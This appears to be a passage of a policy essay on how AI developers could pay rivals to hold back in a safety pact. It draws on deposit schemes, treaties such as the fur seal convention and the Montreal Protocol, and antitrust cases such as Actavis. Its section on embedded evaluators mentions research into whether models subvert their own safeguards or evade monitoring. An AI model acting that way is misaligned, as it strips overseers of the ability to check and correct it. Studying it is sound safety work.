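The receiver can put up money too. In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), each player can pay a deposit to a neutral institution before anyone contributes to a public good. If all the players pay, each gets its deposit back after contributing its share and loses it if it doesn't contribute. If any player doesn't pay, the institution returns all the deposits and no player is committed to contributing.

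An earlier version of the paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), shows that the deposit must exceed what a player would save by not contributing, minus the benefit the player would lose from its own contribution. Suppose restraint costs a developer 10 and lowers its own risk by an amount worth 4. The deposit must be above 6, and the developer needs at least 16 in total to pay the deposit and bear the cost of restraint. If it doesn't have that much, the pact has to require less of it.

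The institution that holds the deposits needs very little power, because it only has to refuse to return them. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank as a possible holder, and point out that players who want their deposits back can reasonably be required to prove that they contributed. That would suit AI developers, since each knows far more about its own training runs than anyone else does.

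A deposit can also keep a pact stable when developers give no weight to future payoffs (δ = 0). In the example, the receiver then needs 14 to stay, and the payer will put at most 10 into escrow. A deposit of 4 from the receiver makes up the difference. But if leaving would win the receiver a prize worth 1,000, the deposit would have to be 984. No developer could set aside the full value of winning the AI race, because much of that value doesn't exist until the developer wins.

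When budgets are tight, Gerber and Wichardt propose working in stages, with smaller deposits that the institution returns every year or month. This works if cheating in each stage offers only a small gain, but fails if a single stage could decide the race. Deposits also help a safety pact by tying up money that developers could otherwise spend on chips.

In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) instead start with a single large payment from each country into a fund, which invests the money. They show that a well-designed club of this kind can solve both free-rider problems by getting countries to join and then to keep their promises.

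### Vesting equity

Shares that vest over time work similarly. Many companies give employees shares over about four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. A trust could hold shares in a rival for L, the leading developer, and release a quarter of them to L after each year of restraint.

One such grant becomes a weaker incentive as it vests. L has the whole grant at stake in the first year but only a quarter in the fourth, when L may be most tempted to leave. If the payers added a new four-year grant every year, L would eventually have between one and a half and two and a half years' worth of shares to lose at any time.

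The value of the shares is harder to set in advance. Unlike cash in escrow, the shares may be worth least when L most needs a reason to stay, because investors will sell if they expect the pact to fail or the payer to fall behind.

### Minimum participation clauses

Under a minimum participation clause, a pact takes effect only if enough developers join. The strictest version is Gerber and Wichardt's rule that everyone gets a refund unless everyone pays in. In the original three-developer example, requiring all three to join would make M and F's threat to drop their restraint a term of the pact. If L believed the threat, L would no longer need to be paid to stay.

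However, M and F would still do better to ignore the clause once L had left, so L could doubt the clause just as it doubts the threat. The clause is also unattractive on safety grounds, since it relies on a threat to cancel everybody's restraint. A lower threshold, such as five developers out of six, would preserve some restraint after a departure, but wouldn't deter the first developer from leaving.

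A developer might also refuse to sign only because it expects the others to refuse. Gerber and Wichardt find that if the institution keeps a small fee from each deposit, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody pays in and one in which nobody does. A refund bonus could help. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do, so signing is worthwhile even for a party that expects the effort to fail. If an external funder made this offer and every developer signed, the funder would pay nothing. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments, though the participants have much less to lose than AI companies.

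### When the members renegotiate

The parties may want to change the terms later, and the receiver's restraint can itself give the payer a reason to do so. Suppose the receiver has fallen behind after a few years of holding back, so leaving would now bring it only 12 in the first year and 6 a year after that. With δ at 0.9, the smallest payment that keeps it in the pact falls from 2.3 to 0.6, and the payer can insist on the lower figure. A receiver that foresees this will ask for more money at the start or refuse to join.

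Renegotiation can also strengthen a pact. Weikard and Dellink divide a century of climate policy into two periods, with a new treaty in the second. They give the whole surplus of the second treaty to countries that belonged to both, while newcomers get only what they could have had outside it, so early members are rewarded later. The others can also punish a country that leaves early by moving to whichever stable second treaty is worst for it.

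They test this in the twelve-region STACO model:

| When the regions renegotiate | Members in the first period | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 46% |
| After 20 years | 12 | 59% |
| After 30 years | 11 | 62% |
| After 50 years | 8 | 57% |
| After 90 years | 5 | 47% |

If the regions renegotiate after 10 or 20 years, all twelve can belong to the first treaty, but the second has only five members: the United States, Eastern Europe, China, India and a group of fast-growing Asian economies. If they wait 30 years, the first treaty has one fewer member, but the other eleven regions stay together for longer.

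The countries stay in the first treaty because of what they could gain or lose in the second. With renegotiation after 30 years, Japan pays $779 billion in the first period and would save $650 billion by leaving if it faced no later punishment. AI developers could copy this with a short first agreement and a valuable second one. But if they expect the race to end within a few years, the second agreement may be worth too little to keep them in the first. The model also assumes that countries make the agreed payments within each period, so a pact would still need escrow or something similar.

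Promises to outsiders are less reliable. In *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, Miller and Watson (2025) study a coalition that also tries to influence players who don't belong to it. In their model, no court enforces agreements, and only members take part when the coalition renegotiates. Miller and Watson prove that the coalition can't motivate outsiders with rewards or punishments due after the next renegotiation, because the members will then choose what suits them best, whatever they promised.

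If the coalition renegotiates every period, it has to pay an outsider within the same period, after the outsider has done its part. Each member pays only because the others would punish it for refusing. Members can therefore hold each other to long-term promises but can make only short-term deals with outsiders.

If a pact's members want to pay a Chinese developer to hold back without joining, they should offer cash or computing power every few months. The developer would have good reason to doubt a promise of shares in 2030, unless a trust already held them. A developer that joins can more safely accept delayed payment, because it can defend its share whenever the members renegotiate.

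The arrangement is also good for the members. In Miller and Watson's example with three identical countries, two of which form the coalition, each member contributes 1 unit of effort and the outsider contributes 1.5, if enforcement isn't a constraint. The members pay the outsider for its extra effort but ignore how much their own effort would benefit it. The outsider ends up with a lower payoff than the members.

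Miller and Watson also show that, without a court, players can sustain cooperation only if their combined gain from cheating for one period is at most δ/(1 − δ) times what they would jointly lose each period if cooperation broke down. In the example of the payer and receiver, the receiver gains 14 by cheating, and the two would together lose 9 a year after a breakdown. They can sustain cooperation at a δ of 0.9, where the limit is 81, but not at 0.5, where the limit of 9 is below the receiver's gain.

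### Waiting to be paid

Even a payment made on time can do harm, because developers that expect payment may no longer hold back without it. *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models identical countries that suffer a penalty, such as a loss of reputation, if they stay out of a treaty. The penalty grows as more countries join. Members may also pay outsiders to cut emissions.

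For a given set of members, these payments can make everyone better off. Each outsider receives just enough to cover the net cost of its own cuts, but it also benefits from the cuts that members buy from the other outsiders, without helping to pay for them. Joining the treaty therefore becomes less attractive.

In an example with 100 countries, 54 join the treaty if there are no side payments, but only 3 join if there are. When pollution is very harmful, total emissions are 73 without side payments and 96 with them. They would be about 99 if no country cooperated, so the payments eliminate nearly all of the treaty's benefit.

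With ten countries, membership falls from nine to six when the treaty allows side payments, but with eight or fewer, every country joins either way. Six companies signed the original White House accord, so the example gives little reason to fear payments among those six. It gives more reason to worry about a wider scheme that includes dozens of smaller developers. The exact numbers also depend on how much Hoel and Schneider assume a country's reputation suffers if it stays out, and they note that paying outsiders might make staying out more acceptable. Anthropic accepted its 14-day wait without payment, but it might not have done so if it had expected a rival or a government to pay it to wait.

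### Racing or entering in order to be paid

A payment based on a developer's outside option also gives the developer a reason to improve that option. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the payer offers the smallest payment that will keep the receiver in the pact. If the receiver buys chips that would let it earn 1 more each year after leaving, it can demand another 0.9 a year for staying. The chips are then worth buying at any cost below 0.9 a year, even if the receiver never switches them on. If the pact later collapses, the receiver can use the chips to race faster than it could have without them.

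Announcing a large training run costs less than buying the chips for it, so a developer could announce one it never meant to start and then accept money to cancel it. The payer would have to work out which plans were real.

New companies might enter for the same reason. At a δ of 0.9, payments of 2.3 a year are worth 23 today. Anyone who could build a credible rival for less than that could make a profit without selling a product. The payer in the example can afford three such receivers, for 6.9 a year, but a fourth would raise the total to 9.2, above its limit of 9. Building a frontier developer costs billions of dollars, which keeps most people out, but a payment large enough to hold back a frontier developer would also be in the billions.

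Basing payments on each developer's position at a date before negotiations began would exclude newcomers and prevent later chip purchases from raising a payment. But some developers will grow for ordinary commercial reasons, and one whose outside option has really improved will leave if its payment stays the same. The pact must therefore either accept some of these departures or raise payments in ways that reward some threats to leave.

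### What someone must observe before the payment is due

All these arrangements depend on a person or institution that can tell whether the receiver has held back. How hard this is depends on what the pact restricts.

| Condition for payment | What an evaluator must see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new model on the market | The developer's public products | It can keep improving models in private |
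| No training run above an agreed size | Computing records from every site and supplier | It could split up a run or rent chips through another company |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Records of how staff and AI agents use the model | Routine coding is hard to separate from research |
| No model above an agreed capability | Unreleased models and their test results | The result depends on how the evaluator runs the tests |

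A capability limit comes closest to the pact's purpose, but it would cause the most disputes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw reasoning. Even so, the measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on METR's judgement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post about the test before it could be published. If billions of dollars had depended on the score, both sides would have had reason to dispute those judgements. Computing power and dates are easier to check, so they are better conditions for payment.

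Environmental economists have studied a similar problem with pollution that nobody can trace to its source. In *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, Petrakis and Xepapadeas designed a mechanism to make countries keep to their agreed emissions even then. But inspectors can usually measure the total pollution in a river or the air, while a secret AI model may leave no visible sign until its developer uses it.

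Imperfect detection makes the pact more expensive. Suppose an evaluator catches a secret breach with probability p each year, and a receiver that escapes detection still collects its payment. The receiver keeps its promise if

x ≥ (1 − δ)(d − v)/p + δ(o − v)

With the original numbers and δ at 0.9, the minimum payment is 2.3 if the evaluator catches every breach, 3.7 if it catches half and 7.9 if it catches a fifth. If it catches a tenth, the minimum is 14.9, which is more than the payer will ever pay. An evaluator can therefore miss many breaches and still be useful, as long as the future matters to both parties. The formula understates the minimum payment if a single year of secret work gives the receiver a lasting lead.

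### Whether embedded evaluators could certify restraint

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted some evaluators.

Anthropic has given METR the broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The team could probably confirm a narrow fact, such as whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

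OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, as described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and plans to test its monitoring systems.
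- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026).

These assignments concern how safe the models are, not how fast OpenAI is developing them. An assessor might learn about a large training run, but it is not instructed to count all the runs or chips. The parties to a pact that limited capability growth would also need to know what happened in the weeks after the assessors left.

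Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Other safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In a payment scheme, the escrow holder could treat such a refusal as a reason to withhold the money.

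Redactions should be less of a problem. Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and the payer may be its closest rival. But the escrow holder only needs to know whether the developer met the condition, so an evaluator could see the full records and report yes or no without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The lack of authority would matter less for an evaluator that certifies payments than for a regulator, because the evaluator only has to withhold its approval and doesn't have to stop a training run. If the developer shut the evaluator out, the contract could stop the payments automatically.

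The evaluators' independence would matter more, since a single answer from them could be worth billions to either side. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. For a side payment, they shouldn't hold equity in the payer either, and neither company should be able to cut the evaluators' budget over an unwelcome answer. The escrow fund could pay them from a fixed fee, as Gerber and Wichardt's institution covers its costs from deposits.

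Ideally, the same evaluator would check every member, so that they all face the same standard. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. That exercise covered the risk from misaligned agents during a single month, and the companies took part voluntarily.

Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that a pact could adapt, in which a developer makes a specific safety claim and evaluators try to verify or disprove it. For a side payment, L might claim that it had started no training run above the agreed size since 1 January, list every site and supplier it used, and open its records. The evaluators would then look for missing chips, unexplained spending and staff who knew of another run. By early December 2026, neither company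 had asked its evaluators to certify a claim like this.

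## Past agreements that paid for restraint

No AI developer is known to have paid a rival to slow down, but governments have made similar bargains for more than a century. In 1911, four countries agreed to share the income from a seal herd so that nobody would hunt it at sea. Since 1991, rich countries have paid poorer ones to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Ecuador asked the rest of the world for money to leave oil in the ground, and gave up in 2013 after collecting almost nothing.

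### Seals in the North Pacific

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands and spend the rest of the year at sea. The United States, Russia and Japan owned the main breeding islands and could take surplus young males there without shrinking the herds. The American government earned substantial royalties on the skins, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*. But Canadian and Japanese crews also hunted the seals in open water, where they killed many nursing mothers and lost many carcasses that sank.

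Two earlier attempts to stop this had failed. In 1893 an international tribunal rejected America's claim to control the hunt and wrote its own rules, but sealing at sea increased and the herd came close to collapse, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. Under its minimum participation clause, it could take effect only if Britain, acting for Canada, also joined. Britain still refused, so the convention lapsed.

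The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911) succeeded with all four. It banned sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel and divided the skins taken on land:

| Owner of the islands | Owner keeps | Others receive |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Russia | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Japan | 70% | United States 10%, Canada 10%, Russia 10% |

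The herds were so depleted that 15% of the skins would not be worth much for several years. The United States therefore advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start and later kept some of their skins until it had recovered the money. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it banned commercial killing. A similar advance from the payer would help with the long delay before a windfall clause pays.

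An owner might also have avoided paying by taking no seals, much as a developer can avoid sharing its profit by spending everything it earns. Russia and Japan could suspend the harvest only during the first five years. After that, they generally had to take at least 5% of their seals each year unless the herd fell below a set size.

Enforcement was fairly simple. The three island owners patrolled the waters around their herds, and any party could seize another's sealing ship and hand it over to its own country for trial. Each party had to close its ports to sealing ships and ban imports of skins without an official mark. Because the treaty valued skins at their London price, and Britain was a party, a ship from a fifth country would have struggled to sell its catch. The import ban therefore also discouraged newcomers from taking up sealing in the hope of being paid to stop.

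### Why a share worked better than a fixed sum

As the herd recovered, sealing at sea would have become more profitable. A fixed payment that was large enough in 1911 could then have become too small, whereas a percentage share grew as the incentive to hunt at sea increased.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States takes 10,000 skins a year. If Japan left the treaty, its crews could take 3,000 skins at sea in the first year, then 500 a year once they had thinned the herd. If Japan values each year's skins at 90% of the previous year's, leaving is worth the same as receiving 750 skins every year. Staying in the treaty gives Japan 15% of the American harvest, or 1,500 skins a year, so it stays.

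If the herd grows until the United States takes 60,000 skins, and the possible catch at sea grows in proportion, leaving would be worth 4,500 skins a year to Japan. A fixed payment of 1,500 would no longer keep Japan in the agreement, but a 15% share would, because it would now be 9,000 skins.

The share also gave each recipient a reason to protect the herd. If fewer than 100,000 seals remained on the American islands, the United States could stop both the harvest and the payments, so a country that cheated would have put its own income at risk. The money came from the extra seals that restraint produced, so the treaty needed no outside funding.

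The American herd grew from roughly 200,000 seals in 1912 to well over a million by 1940. The treaty contributed to this growth, as did Congress's suspension of commercial killing on the islands for five years from 1912. The suspension would have achieved much less if foreign crews had still been hunting seals offshore.

The treaty was to run for 15 years, after which any party could leave on 12 months' notice, but it lasted almost 30. Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals were eating fish that its fishermen wanted, and the treaty ended in October 1941. If the complaint was sincere, the treaty's success had made it a worse deal for Japan, because a bigger herd eats more fish and 15% of the skins no longer made up for the loss. Japan and the United States were also close to war by then, and a larger share of the skins was unlikely to change that.

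In the 1957 *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union again agreed to ban sealing at sea and share the skins, and they set up a joint commission. The convention lapsed in 1984, when the United States did not ratify another extension.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries used only small amounts of them but planned to use more. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays for these countries to switch to substitutes. A country qualifies if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year, according to Green Cooling Initiative's *Ozone Protection Fund* (2024).

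The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Richer parties contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. If the parties can't reach consensus about the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most payers and most recipients.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists the incremental costs a factory can claim, including new equipment, patents, retraining and the early closure of a production line. The fund also takes into account any savings from the new technology. The parties later extended the treaty to HFCs, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. For HFCs, the fund can also cover the profit a producer loses by closing a plant, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

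Two of the HFC rules address problems that an AI pact would also face. Factory capacity is eligible for funding only if it existed by a cut-off date (1 January 2020 for one group of countries and 1 January 2024 for another), so nobody can profit by building a plant and then asking for money to close it. The fund also pays in instalments, and a country must report how it used each instalment before it gets the next.

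According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, of which the fund had approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion. The fund has supported 144 countries and helped eliminate about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much each chemical harms the ozone layer. The approved funding comes to roughly $8,800 a tonne, although some of it went to HFCs and administration. UNEP reports that by mid-2025 the projects had removed 2% more than planned. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

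### How much the trade ban did

The protocol combines payments with a ban on trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and countries that have not joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how this affected India, which had been planning to make and use more CFCs. India signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking as more countries signed and it could get help with the cost of switching only if it joined.

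India's case makes it hard to say how much the money achieved by itself, but the economist Scott Barrett thinks it achieved little. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he argued that side payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation countries can sustain when they must enforce an agreement themselves. He thought the Montreal payments mostly shifted the problem from persuading rich countries to cut their own emissions to making them pay for other countries' cuts.

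That view is harsher than Finus and McGinty's. In their model, payments can greatly enlarge a pact if the members' stakes are unequal enough. But they assume that members pay what they promised, which Barrett doubts.

Recent negotiations give him some support. Donors agreed to a record sum of just under $1 billion in 2023, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The treaty's technical panel estimated a need of at least $1.2 billion for 2027 to 2029, as a UNEP meeting record shows. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, and the Ozone Secretariat notes that $335 million of that was left over from earlier years.

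A trade ban lowers a member's outside option, so a smaller payment is enough to make it stay. In the three-developer example, L needed 6 to stay. If the other members could impose a penalty of 4 on L for leaving, L would need only 2. When L's outside option was 66, a penalty of 2 would have worked as well as the external funder's grant of 2. The penalty also costs less than a grant, because nobody has to carry out the threat if it works.

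But the threat works only if L believes it. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to force countries into a climate treaty may be neither credible nor legitimate. The ozone ban was narrower, and members had a reason to enforce it because it protected their own producers from outsiders' cheap CFCs. Barrett has pointed out that such a ban turns joining into a coordination problem, in which each country wants to join once enough others have.

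### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave three oil fields untouched beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. The fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), held an estimated 846 million barrels, about a fifth of the country's reserves. In return, he asked foreign governments, companies and individuals for $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. That was a little over $4 a barrel, or about $9 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that burning the oil would release.

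The United Nations Development Programme agreed in 2010 to hold the money in a trust fund, which would spend it on renewable energy, conservation and social projects. Larger donors would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador ever drilled. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, and donors had pledged about $100 million more in various forms. Correa cancelled the plan that month, saying the world had failed Ecuador. Drilling produced its first oil in 2016.

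Correa blamed the hypocrisy of rich countries, which emit most of the carbon dioxide, but donors had more specific objections. Germany had been the most promising donor, but its development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute from 2010, partly because other oil producers might then ask for money not to drill. Others doubted that Ecuador would keep its word. Correa had always had a backup plan to drill, a later president could reverse the decision, and the government had defaulted on some of its foreign debt in 2008. The financial crisis that year also left donors with less to give.

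The refund was sensible but a weak guarantee. It would have worked like the deposits in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme if a neutral party had kept the money, but the trust fund was going to spend it. Donors would have had to recover it from a government that had recently refused to pay other creditors. The refund was also fixed in dollars, while the value of the oil could rise. The payments would have stopped after 13 years, and Ecuador would still have had the oil.

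The free-rider problem was probably enough to make the plan fail even if donors had trusted Ecuador completely, because no country lost anything by waiting for the others to pay. Part of the climate benefit was also doubtful, since other producers could pump more oil to replace Ecuador's.

In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the fields, even though no foreign payment was on offer. The constitutional court had given the government a year to withdraw if the measure passed, but a year later the government had barely begun closing wells and expected the work to take about five more years. The payment Ecuador required for restraint evidently depended on who was deciding. The payment an AI developer would require may also depend on who decides, if its founders, investors and employees disagree about how dangerous its models are.

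### Why two lasted and one did not

| | Fur seals | Ozone | Yasuní |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others could detect a breach | Patrols and marks on legal skins | National reports and measurements of the air | Wells and roads visible from above |
| Who benefited from restraint | Mainly the four parties | Everyone | Everyone |
| Penalty for leaving | Loss of the skins and the main markets | Loss of funding and trade | A refund to donors |
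| Source of the money | The restored herd | Compulsory shares from rich members | Voluntary donations |
| Outcome | Held from 1911 to 1941 | Still in force | Abandoned in 2013 |

Yasuní was at least as easy to monitor as the other two, so poor monitoring cannot explain its failure. It differed most clearly in who paid and what happened to those who didn't. The United States could keep its 70% only if it delivered the rest, and rich countries negotiated their ozone contributions as members of a treaty they wanted to preserve. Countries that gave Ecuador no money faced no consequences. Three cases can't settle which feature mattered most, but they suggest that voluntary funding is the weakest of these arrangements.

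The ozone treaty also had an advantage that owed little to its design, because manufacturers had found substitutes for most uses of CFCs. A factory could switch chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, so the fund had to pay only for the conversion and not for the loss of the whole business. Ecuador had no comparable way to keep earning money from oil it left in the ground, so it based its price on lost revenue.

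### What carries over to AI developers

Frontier AI, like the seal trade, has few important parties. Six companies signed the original White House accord, compared with four governments in 1911. Barrett argues that small groups cooperate more easily, partly because their members deal with each other often and can respond in kind. AI developers already deal with each other constantly as customers, suppliers and shareholders.

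AI developers also have far more money. Donors' total pledges to the Multilateral Fund over more than three decades are less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The members of a pact could therefore finance payments that would be impossible for most foundations and difficult for many governments. But the payments would also have to be larger. A developer that holds back a new model can still sell its old one, but customers would value it less, so payments that covered only the developer's extra costs would leave out most of what it gives up.

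Restraint is much harder to observe in AI. A sealing ship has to go to sea and sell its skins, and even a hidden chemical plant leaves traces. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Ozone Secretariat now reports a gap between declared and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so evaluators inside the companies would have to do the monitoring that patrol ships did for sealing and air measurements do for chemicals.

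Breaking an agreement could also bring a more lasting advantage in AI than it could in sealing. A crew that broke the seal treaty could have had a good season, but it could not have won permanent control of the herd, and the other parties could have retaliated the next summer. A developer that breaks a safety pact might gain a lead that its rivals never close. The 15% share kept Japan in the treaty for decades because Japan would have lost future shares by breaking it. An AI developer may expect only a few more payments before one developer wins, so it would have less reason to keep to a pact.

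Seals taken this year also reduce what everybody can take next year, so the parties could see that restraint left them more to take later. This incentive is weaker in AI. If a slower pace lowers the risk of disaster, the members can expect to have more to share in the future, but they would be relying on estimates of the danger, whereas the parties to the seal agreement could count the animals.

Controls on advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, since a developer without computing power can't race for long. The American controls currently apply to Chinese developers whatever they do. India could escape the trade ban by joining the treaty, and a Chinese developer would have a similar reason to join a pact if membership restored its access to chips. But the other members would have to be able to check its restraint, because the chips would make it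 a more dangerous rival if it cheated.

The baseline a pact uses to set limits also matters. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave Russia a limit equal to its 1990 emissions. By 2005 Russia's emissions were almost 29% lower, mainly because its economy had shrunk, and Barrett explains that Russia joined because it could sell the unused allowance. The side payment secured Russia's membership without requiring any restraint. An AI pact would repeat this mistake if it based each developer's computing limit on announced plans and let developers sell what they didn't use.

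In all three cases, a government offered the restraint, and governments may lawfully agree to limit their own country's trade. Companies have less freedom to make such agreements, and some drug makers have faced competition cases for paying rivals to delay cheaper medicines.

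## Competition law and payments for restraint

Suppose two companies sell the same product and earn 40 each, but either would earn 100 as the only seller. One could pay the other 50 to stop selling. Each would be 10 better off, and their customers would pay higher prices. Competition law exists largely to stop deals like this. A side payment in a safety pact looks similar, because one developer gives another something of value for competing less hard.

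The test for whether a pact can afford to keep its members doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of deal. In the three-developer example, the developers get 90 in total without a pact and 120 if all three join one. The extra 30 could come from a lower risk of disaster, which also benefits the public, or from customers paying more for older models. The pact passes the test either way, but a court would want to know where the extra 30 came from.

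### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements between competitors, usually to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market, whatever the companies' reasons. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by improving a product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

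Defendants rarely win under the per se rule. The Justice Department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly might fall under either the per se rule or the rule of reason. It limits what the members produce, which is a reason to apply the per se rule. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. But if AI developers only agreed to run the same safety tests before releasing a model, the agreement would be more like a product standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

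Paying a member to hold back makes a court more likely to apply the per se rule. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two bar exam preparation companies had competed in Georgia. One agreed to leave the state, and the other agreed not to compete with it elsewhere and to pay it $100 for each student plus 40% of revenue above $350. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face.

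AI developers would reply that they wanted to prevent a disaster, not raise prices. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The ruling is a problem for a safety pact, because its members would be making almost the same claim about the AI race.

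The developers could argue instead that the pact benefits competition by giving customers a safer product. This argument works fairly well for tests before release but less well for a limit on internal research, which customers never see. Courts have not always been strict about what counts as such a benefit. In 1993 a federal appeals court sent back a case about universities that had agreed on how much financial aid to offer, because the trial judge had given too little weight to the social benefits the universities claimed.

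### What happened in Actavis

The closest precedent for a side payment is *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay had a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel it sold. Actavis and Paddock applied to sell cheaper generic versions, and Par agreed to share Paddock's legal costs in return for part of its profits. Solvay sued for patent infringement.

They settled in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others accepted similar terms. In an ordinary settlement, the company accused of infringement pays the patent holder. Here the patent holder, Solvay, paid $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to Actavis. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside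 the Justice Department, said those services were worth little and that Solvay was paying its rivals not to compete.

The lower courts dismissed the case because the deal kept the generics out for no longer than a valid patent would have. The Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to three. It gave the example of a patent that brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left, for a total of $500 million. If a rival defeated the patent, much of that money would go to consumers through lower prices. If the patent holder pays the rival to stay away, the two companies can divide the $500 million between them at consumers' expense.

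The Court declined to presume that such payments are illegal, as the FTC had asked. It told judges to use the rule of reason and to consider:

- how large the payment is;
- how it compares with the legal costs the payer expected to save;
- whether it pays for other services;
- whether there is any other convincing justification.

A large payment that nobody can explain suggests that the patent holder doubted its patent and was buying protection from competition.

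### How the test would apply to a safety pact

Courts would probably treat a paid pact between rivals no more leniently than the Supreme Court did in *Actavis*. The Court applied the rule of reason partly because a valid patent would have let Solvay exclude its rivals anyway. No AI developer has a legal right to stop another from training a model, so a judge might follow *Palmer* instead and condemn the pact without weighing its benefits.

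Suppose a judge did apply *Actavis* to a deal in which M pays L $2 billion to delay its next model by six months, and L spends an extra $300 million on safety testing in that time. M could explain $300 million as payment for a service. The other $1.7 billion replaces the profit L would have made by competing, which is the kind of payment the Court found suspicious.

Unfortunately, this is also the part that keeps L in the pact, because much of what L would get by leaving is the profit from racing ahead. M could pay only for L's extra testing, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund mostly pays for the extra cost of switching chemicals. Such a payment would be easier to defend in court but would often be too small to keep L from leaving.

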